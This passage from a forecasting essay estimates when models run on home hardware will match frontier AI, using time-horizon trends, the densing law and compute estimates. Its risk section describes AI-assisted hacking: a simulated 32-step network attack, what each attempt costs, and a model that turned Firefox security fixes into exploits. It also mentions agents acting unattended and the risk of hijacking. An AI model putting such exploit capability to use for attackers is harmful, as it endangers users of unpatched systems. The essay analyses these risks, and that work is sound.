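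*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the test, released in November, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Local models could therefore match Mythos Preview on coding tasks and still be poor at deciding what is worth doing.

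### Day-long tasks in tests and at work

At 80% success, Mythos Preview had a horizon of only about 3.1 hours. Reaching eight hours takes

log<sub>2</sub>(8 / 3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings

At four months per doubling, the frontier would have reached eight hours around September 2026. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, which justifies using the same doubling times. The dates for local models in the table are the frontier dates plus the lag.

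| Lag | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | January 2027 | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| 12 months | July 2027 | September 2027 | December 2027 |
| 22 months | May 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The date depends more on the assumed lag, which moves it by 16 months, than on the assumed doubling time, which moves it by five. Better measurements of how far local agents trail the frontier would therefore improve the forecast more than another measurement of how fast the frontier is advancing.

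These dates are for test tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and progress on real work is slower. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) cites internal OpenAI figures showing that the company's agents now complete 35% of research tasks that would take a programmer four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the share rose from 23% to 46%. Success also varied widely by type of work, with a rate of 79% for monitoring a model's training but only 25% for writing code to run models.

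Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, give a rough way to extend this trend. A success rate of 13% means odds of 0.15 to 1, and 35% means 0.54 to 1, so the odds rose 3.6-fold in about seven months. Reaching 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, requires a further 7.4-fold rise. At the same pace, this would take 11 months, until September 2027. Local models with a 12-month lag would follow in September 2028, a year later than in the table. The trend is weak evidence because it rests on only two data points, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved.

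Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concluding that such charts badly mislead people about current abilities and future growth. He points out that the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is a good reason not to apply the charts to office work, but METR does not claim that they apply. It says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that its task times are for someone new to the project. Growth may also have been slow partly because people gave better agents harder jobs.

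### Fewer parameters for the same score

A different method ignores the frontier and asks how quickly models with a given ability are shrinking. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* describes the best-known estimate. It uses the idea of capability density:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

The effective parameters are the number that a reference model would need to get the same score. A 10-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 40-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 4. From February 2023 to April 2025, the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.5 months. If that continues, the time needed to shrink a model from N<sub>0</sub> parameters to N without lowering its score is

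months = 3.5 × log<sub>2</sub>(N<sub>0</sub> / N)

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, has 753 billion parameters (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). A gaming card can fit a model with 30 billion. Matching GLM-5.2 at that size would take 4.65 halvings of the parameter count, or 16 months, so an equally good model for a gaming card would arrive in October 2027.

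The law is based on tests of 51 base models, which had not had the training that turns a model into an assistant or agent. The tests covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and writing short programs. The model size needed to carry out a long plan may not shrink at the same rate.

Other estimates concern training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the compute needed to match an existing score falls by a median of 16-fold a year, halving every 2.9 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three slower estimates, with halving times of 6 to 8 months.

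Parameter counts should fall more slowly than compute. As a rule of thumb, training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a dense model with half the parameters and the same number of training tokens per parameter needs a quarter of the compute. Parameters would therefore halve once for every two halvings of compute.

AIMultiple, an industry analyst, tracked 99 models released up to October 2026. Its density measure grew by 105% in 2026, after growing by 362% in 2025. The measure divides scores by active parameters, training compute and price, so it is only loosely comparable with the densing law.

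| Estimate | Parameters halve about every | GLM-5.2's level in 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Densing law | 3.5 months | October 2027 |
| MIRI's median | 6 months | September 2028 |
| AIMultiple's rate for 2026 | 12 months | late 2030 |
| Slower compute estimates | 12 to 16 months | 2031 to 2032 |

The estimates span almost five years, but even the earliest date was far too late as measured by the popular Artificial Analysis index. Qwen3.8-27B came out in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and scored only one point lower. Comparing total parameters may overstate how much shrinking was necessary, because GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token. The Qwen model may also be better at the index's tests than at other work.

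Epoch AI cautions that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of this progress may come from better training data instead of new algorithms. Better data would help small models too, but improvements in data are harder to predict than a steady trend.

Anthropic has not published the size of Mythos Preview. An outsider's guess, and it is only a guess, is 10 trillion parameters. Shrinking a model of that size to 30 billion parameters takes 8.4 halvings. Under the densing law, a 30-billion-parameter model would match Mythos Preview in August 2028, seven months later than the longest lag above implies. Each halving of the guessed size would make that date 3.5 months earlier.

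### What forecasters expect

In mid-2026, *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicted that a model in GLM-5.2's class would run on a single 32 GB RTX 5090 in about 18 months, and called this estimate conservative. Osman runs a company that helps customers host their own models, so he has a commercial interest in the prediction. His argument relies on the densing law and on what old hardware can now do. For example, the RTX 3090, a 24 GB card from 2020, once ran Llama 2 and now runs 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, which he says are better than the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

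Qwen3.8-27B arguably fulfilled this forecast more than a year early, if "class" means a score on the Artificial Analysis index. It is less clear that the forecast has come true for agents, because AISI has not published results for the Qwen model on the long simulated attack it used to test GLM-5.2. Osman also compares the earlier Qwen3.6-27B with a 397-billion-parameter model from the same maker. The smaller model won on some coding tests but lost several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

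In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder expects a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 to fit in the 16 GB of memory of a cheaper computer, such as a basic MacBook Air, by early 2029. He bases this on the upward trend in test scores, a lag of about four months for open-weight models, and a further delay for models small enough for a laptop. The date is cautious because he assumes laptops won't improve. But he expects matching Fable 5 in real use to take another 6 to 12 months, until mid-2029 to early 2030.

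The densing law gives a similar estimate. If Fable 5 also had 10 trillion parameters, shrinking it to the 8 billion that fit comfortably on such a laptop would take 10.3 halvings, or three years from its release in June 2026. The two estimates may agree by coincidence, because Fable 5's size is unknown.

Extending a trend in a straight line can be badly misleading. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) did this with the lag of open models on one benchmark and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. The post treats the date as a joke and goes on to look at 18 benchmarks, because one gives an incomplete picture. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still put GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model at hacking, six to seven months behind.

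MIRI's post forecasts that the compute needed for a given score will fall about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% confidence interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. That interval ranges from the required compute halving once a year to halving about every seven weeks.

### What could break the trend

A memory shortage would weaken these forecasts less than one might expect. Local models have improved for years on laptops with at most 128 GB of memory, a limit that ailocal, in *The Hardware Stood Still*, expects to last at least through 2026. Neither Pateder's forecast nor the densing-law dates assume more memory. If prices rose, fewer people could buy a suitable machine, but existing owners could still download better models. Osman claims that the RTX 3090 now sells for more than its original price. If so, buyers already value memory highly, even on six-year-old cards.

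Limits on distillation could lengthen the lag between frontier and local models. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier by exploiting loopholes in US export controls and by large-scale training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it is not a neutral source. If it is right, better detection of this training would slow progress on large Chinese models first, and then on the small models trained on their outputs. But it would not stop companies from distilling their own models. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on Muse Spark, and Google and Alibaba also make both large and small models.

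Outsiders also cannot distil a model that its maker never releases. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi emphasizes that this acceleration is clear only if you include unreleased internal models.

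Local models therefore trail the best internal models by more than public release dates suggest. Outsiders cannot easily judge the evidence for the acceleration, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of what METR considered the most useful evidence. The index used for the estimate also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement.

Developers of open-weight models could also stop releasing the weights of their best models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers three scenarios in which a Chinese company builds a model as strong as Mythos. The company could publish the weights as usual, it could give selected companies access first and consumers limited access later, or companies and ministries could keep the model to themselves. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether Beijing has any way to block the release of such a model, and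 whether Xi Jinping's public commitment to open source will last.

The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk reportedly does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that stronger closed models will cause more alarm about open weights and perhaps lead to burdensome regulation. It also argues that if the US banned open models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, another country would eventually train and release them.

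A compute limit might miss home models entirely. By the rule of thumb, Muse Glimmer took roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk only above 10<sup>25</sup>. A compute limit could still slow local models indirectly, by preventing the release of the large open models they learn from.

The leading open-weight models are getting larger. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Fitting Kimi K3's abilities into 30 billion parameters would take 6.5 halvings of model size, or 23 months under the densing law. A gaming card could therefore run, by about June 2028, an agent that sometimes completes the attack on the undefended network.

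Models must also stop shrinking at some point. If the densing law held for another two years, a model with 0.26 billion parameters could match today's best 30-billion-parameter models. At 4 bits per weight, its file could hold only 130 MB of information, however the model was trained, so it would have to lose many of the facts stored in the larger models. Skills such as planning might need far less storage than facts, and nobody knows how small a model with those skills could be. The limit is therefore more likely to affect phones than gaming cards in the next few years.

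### Why risk may not follow capability

A small improvement in capability can cause a large jump in risk. Fox calls this a threshold effect in *5 Takes on Mythos*. He also notes that the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned expert assessment, discussed AI-assisted hacking largely as a hypothetical in 2025 and cited real incidents in 2026.

AISI's simulated network attack has 32 steps. Under the p<sup>n</sup> formula, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole attack in 3% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 19%, and at 99% in 72%. The formula doesn't account for recovery from errors, but it shows why an agent can improve for a long time without becoming dangerous and then become dangerous within one or two releases.

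Deliberate attackers can rent servers, so they don't have to wait for models on home computers to reach that threshold. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A laptop running at 250 tokens per second would take more than four days to process that many, although caching would shorten this. A home model gives an attacker privacy and avoids server bills, but it is less capable and much slower.

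Computing power also matters. The median researcher at OpenAI now uses 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time each day, at a cost of about $2,400. One agent running around the clock on a home computer would provide only three workdays, even with an equally capable model.

Defenders improve as well, and the lag gives them time to act first. A flaw that a frontier model can find stays exposed to an attacker with an open-weight model for roughly

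exposure = time defenders need to fix it − lag

and there is no exposure if the result is negative. With the six to seven months that Epoch AI gives for hacking, an organisation that fixes its systems within five months is safe from this particular danger. One that takes a year is exposed for five or six months. Models on home computers lag further behind, which gives defenders more time against anyone who relies on them.

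This calculation assumes that attackers have to find the flaws themselves, but Epoch AI showed in October 2026 that they sometimes don't. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. The fixes revealed where the flaws were, so GLM-5.3 could exploit them despite trailing the frontier by months, and only a faster update would have protected users.

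Organisations differ widely in how fast they can react. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match. Both may be right about different targets, since Hugging Face has engineers who can respond within hours, while many hospitals depend on old equipment and outside suppliers.

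Thompson, in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, describes a wider trade-off. If small models gain advanced abilities, people in poorer countries get better tools, but so do cybercriminals. If only large models have those abilities, a few companies and countries dominate.

The risks of mistakes, hijacking and unrequested harm depend much more directly on which models people run at home. A model that can work unattended for a day would give many owners a reason to stop approving each step. If the dates above are right, gaming cards could run such a model between 2027 and 2028. Owners may let models act without approval sooner than that, since some already let much weaker agents work while they are out.
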